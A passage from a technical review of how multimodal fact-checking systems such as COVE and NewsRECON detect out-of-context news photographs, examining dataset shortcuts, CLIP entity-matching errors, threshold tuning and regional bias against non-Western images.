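The models that scored lowest without the articles gained the most from them, and with the articles all five scored within four points of one another. The articles may be less useful for photographs that *The New York Times* had no reason to print. Still, on the 172 photographs in 5Pils-OOC for which reverse image search found nothing, Qwen2.5-VL with the articles beat COVE by more than 8 points. Some of that lead may come from Qwen2.5-VL being newer than the language models in COVE. On the full dataset COVE did better, because it could use the web pages that reverse image search found.

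The team also compared two encoders on the article search without further training. On a separate part of TARA, the large CLIP model scored 46.6 and SigLIP 2 scored 30.6. SigLIP 2 found the exact location for only 1.0% of the photographs, against 16.4% for CLIP. This is surprising because SigLIP 2's embeddings predict a photograph's country well, although that test involves no matching with text. The team suspects that the gap comes from differences in the two models' training data, and found that SigLIP 2's shorter limit on text length did not cause it. A fault in the set-up might also produce an exact-match rate this close to zero, so the test is worth repeating before drawing conclusions about SigLIP 2.

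### NepOOC: a test that punctuation can solve

NepOOC (August 2026) is a set of 545 photographs from Nepali misinformation, each with one true and one false caption. About four-fifths of the captions are in Nepali, and the rest are in English or a mixture. *NepOOC-M* reports that a small CLIP model with frozen encoders and a classifier trained on top detected 58.25% of the false captions. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false captions, was 69.0.

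This result is weak evidence that CLIP can't handle Nepali news, because a model can score well without the photographs. mBERT, a multilingual text model, reached a macro-F1 of 94.65 from the captions alone, because 97.8% of the true captions end in a full stop or its Nepali equivalent, the danda, but only 10.8% of the false ones do. True captions also tend to be longer. A simple classifier that used only punctuation and similar features of style reached 92.5. When the author removed the punctuation and retrained mBERT, its score fell to 73.9.

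Each image appears once with a true caption and once with a false one, so a model can't determine the answer from the image alone. It could still compare the image with the caption, but the best multimodal system hardly did so. Swapping its test images or replacing them with black ones changed at most one of its 228 answers. Many of the images are screenshots of fact-checkers' cards, with a logo and a verdict stamp, instead of the original news photographs.

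CLIP's low score is therefore weak evidence of how well it recognizes Nepali scenes. The score may depend more on CLIP's text encoder, which was trained on English and has few tokens for Nepali script. A classifier on CLIP's text embeddings alone scored 67.5, and adding the photograph raised this by only 1.5 points. An English-trained text encoder is a serious limitation for a newsroom in Kathmandu, but a test of CLIP's image encoder would need captions with matching style and punctuation.

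5Pils-OOC has a similar weakness, since GPT-4 wrote all its true captions and none of its false ones. But it has no training set, so the detectors could not learn this difference from it.

### Results by language are not results by region

M4FC is much larger and more varied than 5Pils-OOC. Geng and colleagues collected 4,982 images and 6,980 claims from 22 fact-checking organizations in 17 countries. The images show 159 countries, with Asia, Africa and Europe the most common continents, and the claims are in ten languages. The tasks include judging whether a claim is true and working out a photograph's context.

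The published results don't include a breakdown by region. The results for judging claims are broken down by language, and they show no simple advantage for Western languages. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash did better on Telugu than on several languages with far more text online, though Telugu was among the weakest languages for the open models. English is an especially poor stand-in for the West here because Factly in India, which publishes in English, Kannada and Telugu, supplied 20.6% of the articles, more than the two American organizations together.

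M4FC supports the earlier finding that the main difficulty is working out an image's context. Given the true context of each image, GPT-4o mini's F1 score for judging English claims rose from 71.9 to 88.9. Web evidence raised it only to 77.6, and context the model predicted itself helped even less. This test used claims as fact-checkers recorded them, so it avoids the circularity of checking captions that GPT-4 wrote from the context. Web pages were scarce here too, and after excluding fact-checkers' pages and anything published too late, the team had evidence for only 48.6% of the images.

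On M4FC, the general multimodal language model Qwen2.5-VL scored 45.0 for predicting locations, while COVE, a specialized system built around CLIP, scored 33.0. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the encoder. M4FC could support a better comparison because its two most common countries, India and the United States, both have many English claims. Testing the same model on photographs from both countries, with similar amounts of web evidence, would remove several other explanations for the drop on 5Pils-OOC.

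*MUNIChus* (Chen, Plum and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for writing news captions in nine languages, also reports results by language only. The paper describes the collection as having more than 700,000 images, but its table counts 145,314 for training and 8,993 for testing. All the photographs, articles and captions come from the BBC, so a Hindi caption reflects the BBC's Hindi service rather than an independent Indian newspaper.

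Aya Vision, an open multimodal language model fine-tuned on MUNIChus, performed best on average. The table shows its CIDEr scores, which measure how much wording its captions share with the BBC's.

| Language | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 100.1 |
| Japanese | 92.6 |
| English | 78.3 |
| Chinese | 67.5 |
| Indonesian | 39.3 |
| Urdu | 37.9 |
| Arabic | 32.7 |
| French | 23.6 |
| Sinhala | 10.2 |

French ranks second to last, far below Hindi and Japanese, so Western languages don't consistently score higher than non-Western ones. French captions also don't necessarily describe French scenes, since the BBC's French service is aimed mainly at Africa. CIDEr scores are hard to compare across languages because they depend on how a language divides into words and how repetitive its captions are. GPT-4o's Hindi score rose from 39.1 to 91.7 when the model received three random examples from the training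 set. Three unrelated examples can't teach a model to recognize Indian politicians, so much of the gain probably came from copying the BBC's Hindi style.

Sinhala was the weakest language for nearly every system. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on too little Sinhala text, which would be a fault of the language model. The team did not test the systems on the article alone, so the scores don't show how much the image encoder contributed.

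### Tests of newer models

Many developers of newer detectors still test them on Western news. *CMIE* (2025) uses NewsCLIPpings to examine how well GPT-4o detects out-of-context images. *E-FreeM2* (2025), which also builds on multimodal language models, reports results on the same test set.

The tests with more non-Western photographs use older or smaller models. M4FC's results are for models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are far behind the strongest models of late 2026. Tonglet and colleagues tested the more recent Qwen3.5 and Molmo2 on TARA, but only Qwen2.5-VL on 5Pils-OOC. Newer or larger models are not always better at this task. Without articles, Qwen3.5-9B scored three points lower on TARA than the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B also did worse than the 7B version.

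The strongest models may have trained on articles about the photographs in these datasets. Tonglet and colleagues expect scores on TARA and 5Pils-OOC to rise for this reason and recommend adding new photographs every quarter or year. Geng and colleagues looked for such an advantage in the models in M4FC by comparing results on claims from 2023 with results on claims from 2024, after the models' training data ended, and found none. If newer models do have this advantage, it may well be larger for events in the United States than for events in South Sudan, because more has been written about the American events. The regional gap would then widen even if the encoder stayed the same.

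## Error analyses: tracing wrong answers to the encoder

The transfer tests show that detectors do badly on photographs from South Asia and East Africa, but an overall score can't show which component failed. Examining individual wrong answers gives a better idea. Tonglet and colleagues did this for COVE, and one of their error categories points to CLIP, which selects the encyclopedia entries that COVE uses to name the people, places and objects in a photograph.

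### How COVE names what a photograph shows

1. Software extracts the people, buildings and products named in the caption and finds their Wikipedia entries.
2. CLIP compares the photograph's embedding with the text embeddings of about six million entity names. COVE adds the five nearest to its list of candidates.
3. COVE keeps every candidate whose name has a similarity score above 0.23 with the photograph.
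4. For the other candidates, COVE downloads up to three pictures from the Wikipedia page and keeps the candidate if one of them is similar enough to the photograph. CLIP makes this comparison for places and objects, with a threshold of 0.7. For people, face-recognition software makes it, with a threshold of 0.92.

The system compares pictures only for low-scoring names, which it can still accept if the pictures match. It accepts high-scoring names without this check, so a wrong name with a score of 0.24 gets through.

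The first step can also cause errors, because the caption may be false. If it names the wrong cathedral and CLIP confuses the two buildings, COVE would treat that name as evidence about the photograph. An English-only SigLIP model confused the cathedrals of São Paulo and Montreal in this way.

### The errors in 200 cases from each test set

Tonglet and colleagues randomly sampled 200 image-caption pairs from each test set and looked for the cause of each wrong verdict. They report only percentages, so the counts in brackets are inferred. The percentages fit 44 errors on NewsCLIPpings and 84 on 5Pils-OOC.

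| Cause of the wrong verdict | NewsCLIPpings | 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong context, from Wikipedia entities | 0.0% (0) | 33.3% (28) |
| Wrong context, from web captions | 6.8% (3) | 14.3% (12) |
| Wrong context, from automatic captions | 9.1% (4) | 7.1% (6) |
| Wrong context, from follow-up questions to Wikipedia | 4.6% (2) | 2.4% (2) |
| Missing context | 54.6% (24) | 36.9% (31) |
| Rule for matching web images | 2.3% (1) | 0.0% (0) |
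| Llama 3's reasoning | 6.8% (3) | 1.2% (1) |
| Unsuitable caption in the dataset | 15.9% (7) | 4.8% (4) |

The difference in the first row is very unlikely to be due to chance. If wrong entities caused the same share of errors in both datasets, the probability of all 28 of these errors falling in 5Pils-OOC would be about one in a million. The 33.3% has a margin of error of about ten points, which may be an underestimate because each photograph in 5Pils-OOC appears with two captions, so the same wrong entity can count twice.

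The NewsCLIPpings sample is also odd because it contains 44 errors in 200 cases, while COVE's overall error rate of 13.3% on that dataset predicts about 27. A random sample would contain that many errors less than once in a thousand times. The 84 errors in the 5Pils-OOC sample match COVE's overall rate on that dataset almost exactly. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy on NewsCLIPpings.

It also does not report how many people classified the errors or how often they agreed. A second opinion would be useful because one case can have several faults, such as a wrong city and a missing date, but the analysis assigns each error to one main category. Tonglet and colleagues say the problem with entities was especially pronounced for African and South Asian photographs, but they give no count by region. Most of the dataset comes from those regions, so most of the errors would too.

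The analysis covers only wrong verdicts, so the zero for NewsCLIPpings does not rule out cases where CLIP chose the wrong entity for a Western photograph but better evidence outweighed it. NewsCLIPpings has more of that evidence. Its web captions are more informative, and, according to the documentation for Tonglet and colleagues' code, it includes a list of likely names and objects from Google's image search that 5Pils-OOC lacks. Some of the 28 errors may therefore come from a mistake that CLIP also makes on Western news, where there is more evidence to correct it.

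Better entity matching could raise accuracy on 5Pils-OOC from 58% to roughly 72% at most, because the 28 errors make up 14% of the 200 cases. Deleting the wrong entities without replacing them would probably help less, because COVE would often have no location at all, and missing context already accounts for 31 of the 84 errors.

Removing the entire entity step could make results worse. COVE scored 20.5 for naming people on 5Pils-OOC, compared with 12.8 for an earlier system without this step. Tonglet and colleagues attribute this improvement to the Wikipedia entities.

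### How a threshold chosen on Western news can fail elsewhere

Tonglet and colleagues tuned all of COVE's settings, including the 0.23 threshold, on 1,500 NewsCLIPpings examples. That threshold may not work on photographs whose scores are distributed differently.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that unrelated entities score 0.18 on average for Western images and 0.21 for others. In both cases the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the threshold is 0.27. The share of unrelated entities that pass is

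$$P(\text{score}>0.27)=1-\Phi\left(\frac{0.27-\mu}{0.03}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average score and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. For Western images, the threshold is three standard deviations above the average, and 0.13% of unrelated entities pass. For the others it is only two standard deviations above, and 2.3% pass. A difference of 0.03 in the average score lets through 17 times as many wrong names. A developer who tested only on Western photographs would see about one wrong name in 740 and conclude that the threshold was safe.

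This example fits the names that COVE takes from the caption better than those it finds by searching. The search returns the five highest-scoring names out of six million. With the same invented numbers, even the fifth-highest unrelated name would score about 0.32 for a Western image and 0.35 for a non-Western one, and both would easily pass the threshold. Real scores don't follow a bell curve so neatly, but a threshold would probably reject few of the highest-scoring wrong names. For the search, it matters more whether the right name scores even higher.

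A common threshold can also reject correct names. Hong and colleagues found that CLIP-filtering favors American and British news sites. Since the captions came from the same web pages as their pictures, this suggests that correct names may score lower outside the West. It does not show that wrong names score higher there, as in the example.

For NewsRECON, Tonglet and colleagues grouped TARA photographs by the score of the top-ranked article and counted how often its location was exactly right. Higher scores generally meant more correct locations. Repeating this analysis for each region would be fairly easy, and would show whether a given score is equally reliable everywhere and whether one threshold can therefore serve all regions.

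### Three causes that the error count can't separate

CLIP's embeddings may distinguish local people and places poorly. The encyclopedia may lack an entry for the right person or place, so even a perfect encoder would return the wrong entry. Or the threshold may be too high or too low. All three problems would appear in the table above as Wikipedia entity errors.

COVE's list of entities may well have thin coverage. It comes from *Open-domain Visual Entity Recognition* (2023), which took 6,063,945 entries from the October 2022 English Wikipedia. Only about a third have a picture in the summary box at the top of the page. COVE can use other pictures from the page, but it can't find a district official in South Sudan who has no English article.

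*CAIRe* (Yayavaram, Yayavaram and colleagues, 2025) got much better results from a list of similar size. It estimates how relevant a picture is to different cultures. It first links the picture to one of six million entries in BabelNet, a multilingual knowledge base, by finding the 20 entries with the most similar pictures and using their names to choose among them. On a test of rare cultural items, it linked 86% of the pictures to exactly the right entry, and most of the misses were pictures of items that BabelNet lacked.

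This suggests that a CLIP-style encoder can identify unfamiliar things if the list includes them. But the system uses a multilingual SigLIP model, and the test was easier than identifying things in news photographs. GPT-4o proposed the 68 items, each had a Wikipedia article, and the researchers chose the photographs by hand. A news photograph of a crowd in Juba may not show anything that has its own article.

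Yayavaram and colleagues also compared their system's cultural ratings with those of people in ten countries. Agreement was generally weaker for Mexico, Egypt and Nigeria than for India, Germany and Russia. The researchers suggest possible reasons: the encoder's training data, the coverage of the knowledge base, and how well the test pictures represented each country. The best version's correlation with local ratings of real photographs was 0.59 for the United States and 0.61 for Nigeria, so the pattern isn't simply Western against non-Western.

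An experiment could separate the three causes in COVE. Researchers would collect news photographs from countries such as Ethiopia, India and the United States, and ask people who know each country to identify the main person, place or object in each one. They would then change one part of the entity step at a time.

| Possible cause | What to measure | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Thin coverage | How often the list contains the right entry | Add the missing entries |
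| Poor embeddings | The right entry's rank among the six million | Use a different encoder |
| Badly placed threshold | Right names rejected and wrong names accepted | Set the threshold separately for each region |

The rank of the right entry doesn't depend on the threshold, so a low rank suggests that the encoder caused the error. A comparison of Americans with Ethiopians should use entries with equally long articles and similar numbers of pictures, because otherwise the Americans might just be more famous. Each new encoder would also need its own threshold.

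The last step would be to give Llama 3 the right entries and count how many verdicts change. Yayavaram and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the retrieved Wikipedia pages with the correct ones to measure how much the retrieval errors hurt performance. An easier test is already possible because the COVE team has published the evidence it collected for 5Pils-OOC. Anyone could delete the entities that CLIP chose from that evidence and rerun the later steps.

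Newer matching methods may reduce these errors. *WikiCLIP* (Ning, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) represents each entity with a language model's embeddings, which carry more knowledge about it than CLIP's embedding of its name. *Seeing and Knowing in the Wild* (Zhou, Halilaj and colleagues, 2025) adds descriptions and the relations between entities, and its smallest model improved accuracy by 10.5% on entities absent from training. Both teams tested on OVEN, the benchmark that supplied COVE's list. OVEN combines 14 older datasets of things like animals, cars and landmarks, so the gains may be smaller for politicians and street scenes.

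### When the people in a photograph mislead the system

One of NewsRECON's errors seems to come from how its CLIP encoders respond to a person's appearance. Tonglet and colleagues examined six TARA photographs that Qwen2.5-VL located correctly on its own but incorrectly when given NewsRECON's articles. One shows the aftermath of the earthquake in Haiti. NewsRECON matched it with articles about China, apparently because the picture includes an East Asian emergency doctor, although everyone else in it appeared to be Caribbean. In three other cases, the useful clue was a celebrity or text on a building, details that NewsRECON tends to miss.

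In *GeoBiaset*, Niccoli, Dani and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of error in a controlled experiment, which is stronger evidence than a single photograph. They took 329 photographs with known locations, 47 from each of seven regions, and used an image generator to insert a person into the foreground. They made 28 versions of each photograph, varying the person's apparent race, gender and clothing. The location, and therefore the right answer, was the same in every version.

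Inserting a person cut the accuracy of GeoCLIP, a location tool built on CLIP's image encoder, from 81.9% to 55.3%. An answer counted as correct if it was within 2,500 km. To check whether the person had simply hidden useful scenery, the team covered the same area in the original and edited pictures. Accuracy was then 73.4% and 72.7%. By also blurring the faces, they could divide the loss of 26.6 points roughly as follows:

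| Source of the loss | Points |
|---|---|
| Scenery hidden by the person | 8.5 |
| Other changes made by the image generator | 0.7 |
| The person's face | 8.4 |
| The person's clothing, body and other features | 9.0 |

Clothing associated with a race often made the errors worse. It lowered accuracy by a further 15.5 points for Black people and 10.6 for East Asian people, but only 1.6 for white people, and made almost no difference for Middle Eastern people. Recognizable landmarks reduced but did not eliminate the effect of inserting a person.

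The wrong answers often moved towards the region associated with the person's race. For each of the three specialized location tools, this happened in more than 28% of the cases where the original answer was outside that region. Some of these moves would occur by chance, since answers spread evenly over seven regions would fall in any one of them 14% of the time. Still, the experiment is good evidence that such tools use people's appearance as a clue to location. That clue is wrong for the aid workers, migrants and visiting politicians who often appear in news photographs.

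The experiment doesn't show whether GeoCLIP's tendency comes from CLIP or from its later training on photographs with coordinates. Datasets of such photographs are geographically uneven too. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) reports that Africa accounts for 4.0% of the locations in OSV-5M, a large training set for location tools, and less than 2% in each of two sets drawn from Flickr.

Regional gaps also appear when faces can't be a clue. *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang et al., February 2025) tested four multimodal language models on Google Street View images, in which Google blurs faces. One was a larger version of LLaVA-1.6, the model that writes COVE's automatic captions. It named the right city for 27.0% of images from a group of mainly Western countries, 7.2% of those from Africa, and 6.7% each for Latin America and Eastern Europe. GPT-4o was much more accurate but still had a gap,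 with 82.6% for the Western group and 55.8% for Africa.

The models often defaulted to famous cities. When GPT-4o received images from ten Nigerian cities, it answered "Lagos" 43.7% of the time, although only a tenth of the images came from there. A wrong answer of "Lagos" may mislead a fact-checker more than an obvious error would, because the country is right and the city sounds plausible. These errors may come from the language model as well as the image encoder.

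### From a wrong name to a wrong verdict

In a hypothetical case, a fact-checker submits a photograph of a protest in Gondar, Ethiopia, with an accurate caption that gives the city and date.

CLIP ranks "Asmara", the capital of neighbouring Eritrea, among the five nearest names, with a score of 0.25. That is above the 0.23 threshold, so COVE keeps the name without comparing any pictures. COVE then adds it to the automatic description of the photograph that it gives Llama 3. The prompt includes a warning that Google's suggested entities may be irrelevant, but no such warning about this description. Little in the prompt therefore marks the name as unreliable, and Llama 3 gives the location as Asmara.

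The wrong city can then lead to a wrong date. When COVE has a location and an event but no date, Llama 3 writes questions about the location and event and answers them from Wikipedia. This step raised COVE's date score on 5Pils-OOC from 3.3 to 7.0, but if the city is wrong, it may find the date of a different protest. Finally, Llama 3 compares the caption with this context, finds that the city and date don't match, and labels the accurate caption out of context.

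Tonglet and colleagues give a real example from NewsCLIPpings of the last part of this chain. COVE misidentified a beach on Edisto Island, South Carolina, as Honeymoon Island State Park, and Llama 3 rejected the accurate caption. The paper doesn't trace the misidentification to CLIP.

A stronger language model might ignore some wrong evidence. *RAVENEA* (2025) asked multimodal models questions about culture in pictures, giving them either unrelated documents or documents that CLIP had retrieved. With unrelated documents, accuracy was 12.4 points lower for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only 1.9 points lower for the much larger InternVL3-78B. Wrong entities may be harder to ignore than unrelated documents, though, because a nearby city is more plausible than a random topic.

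False alarms would take up much of a fact-checker's time. If COVE performed as it did on 5Pils-OOC, only 55% of its "out of context" verdicts would be right when half the submitted captions were false, and only 12% when one in ten was false.

People may also trust the context too much. In a study by Tonglet and colleagues, three students judged captions for 30 NewsCLIPpings photographs, first without COVE's context and then with it. Their majority-vote accuracy rose from 34.4% to 85.6%, and the share of answers they felt highly confident about rose from 12.6% to 58.9%. COVE had correctly judged an earlier caption for each of these photographs, so the study doesn't show how people respond when the context is wrong. The team recommends reusing the context to check later captions for the same photograph, but this would also repeat any mistake in it.

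Tonglet and colleagues say that COVE's predicted context is still far from good enough, and that such tools should only assist a human expert. The expert needs to be able to check where a name came from. If COVE displayed "Asmara" with its score and a picture from the Wikipedia page, the expert could compare the two places before rejecting the caption.
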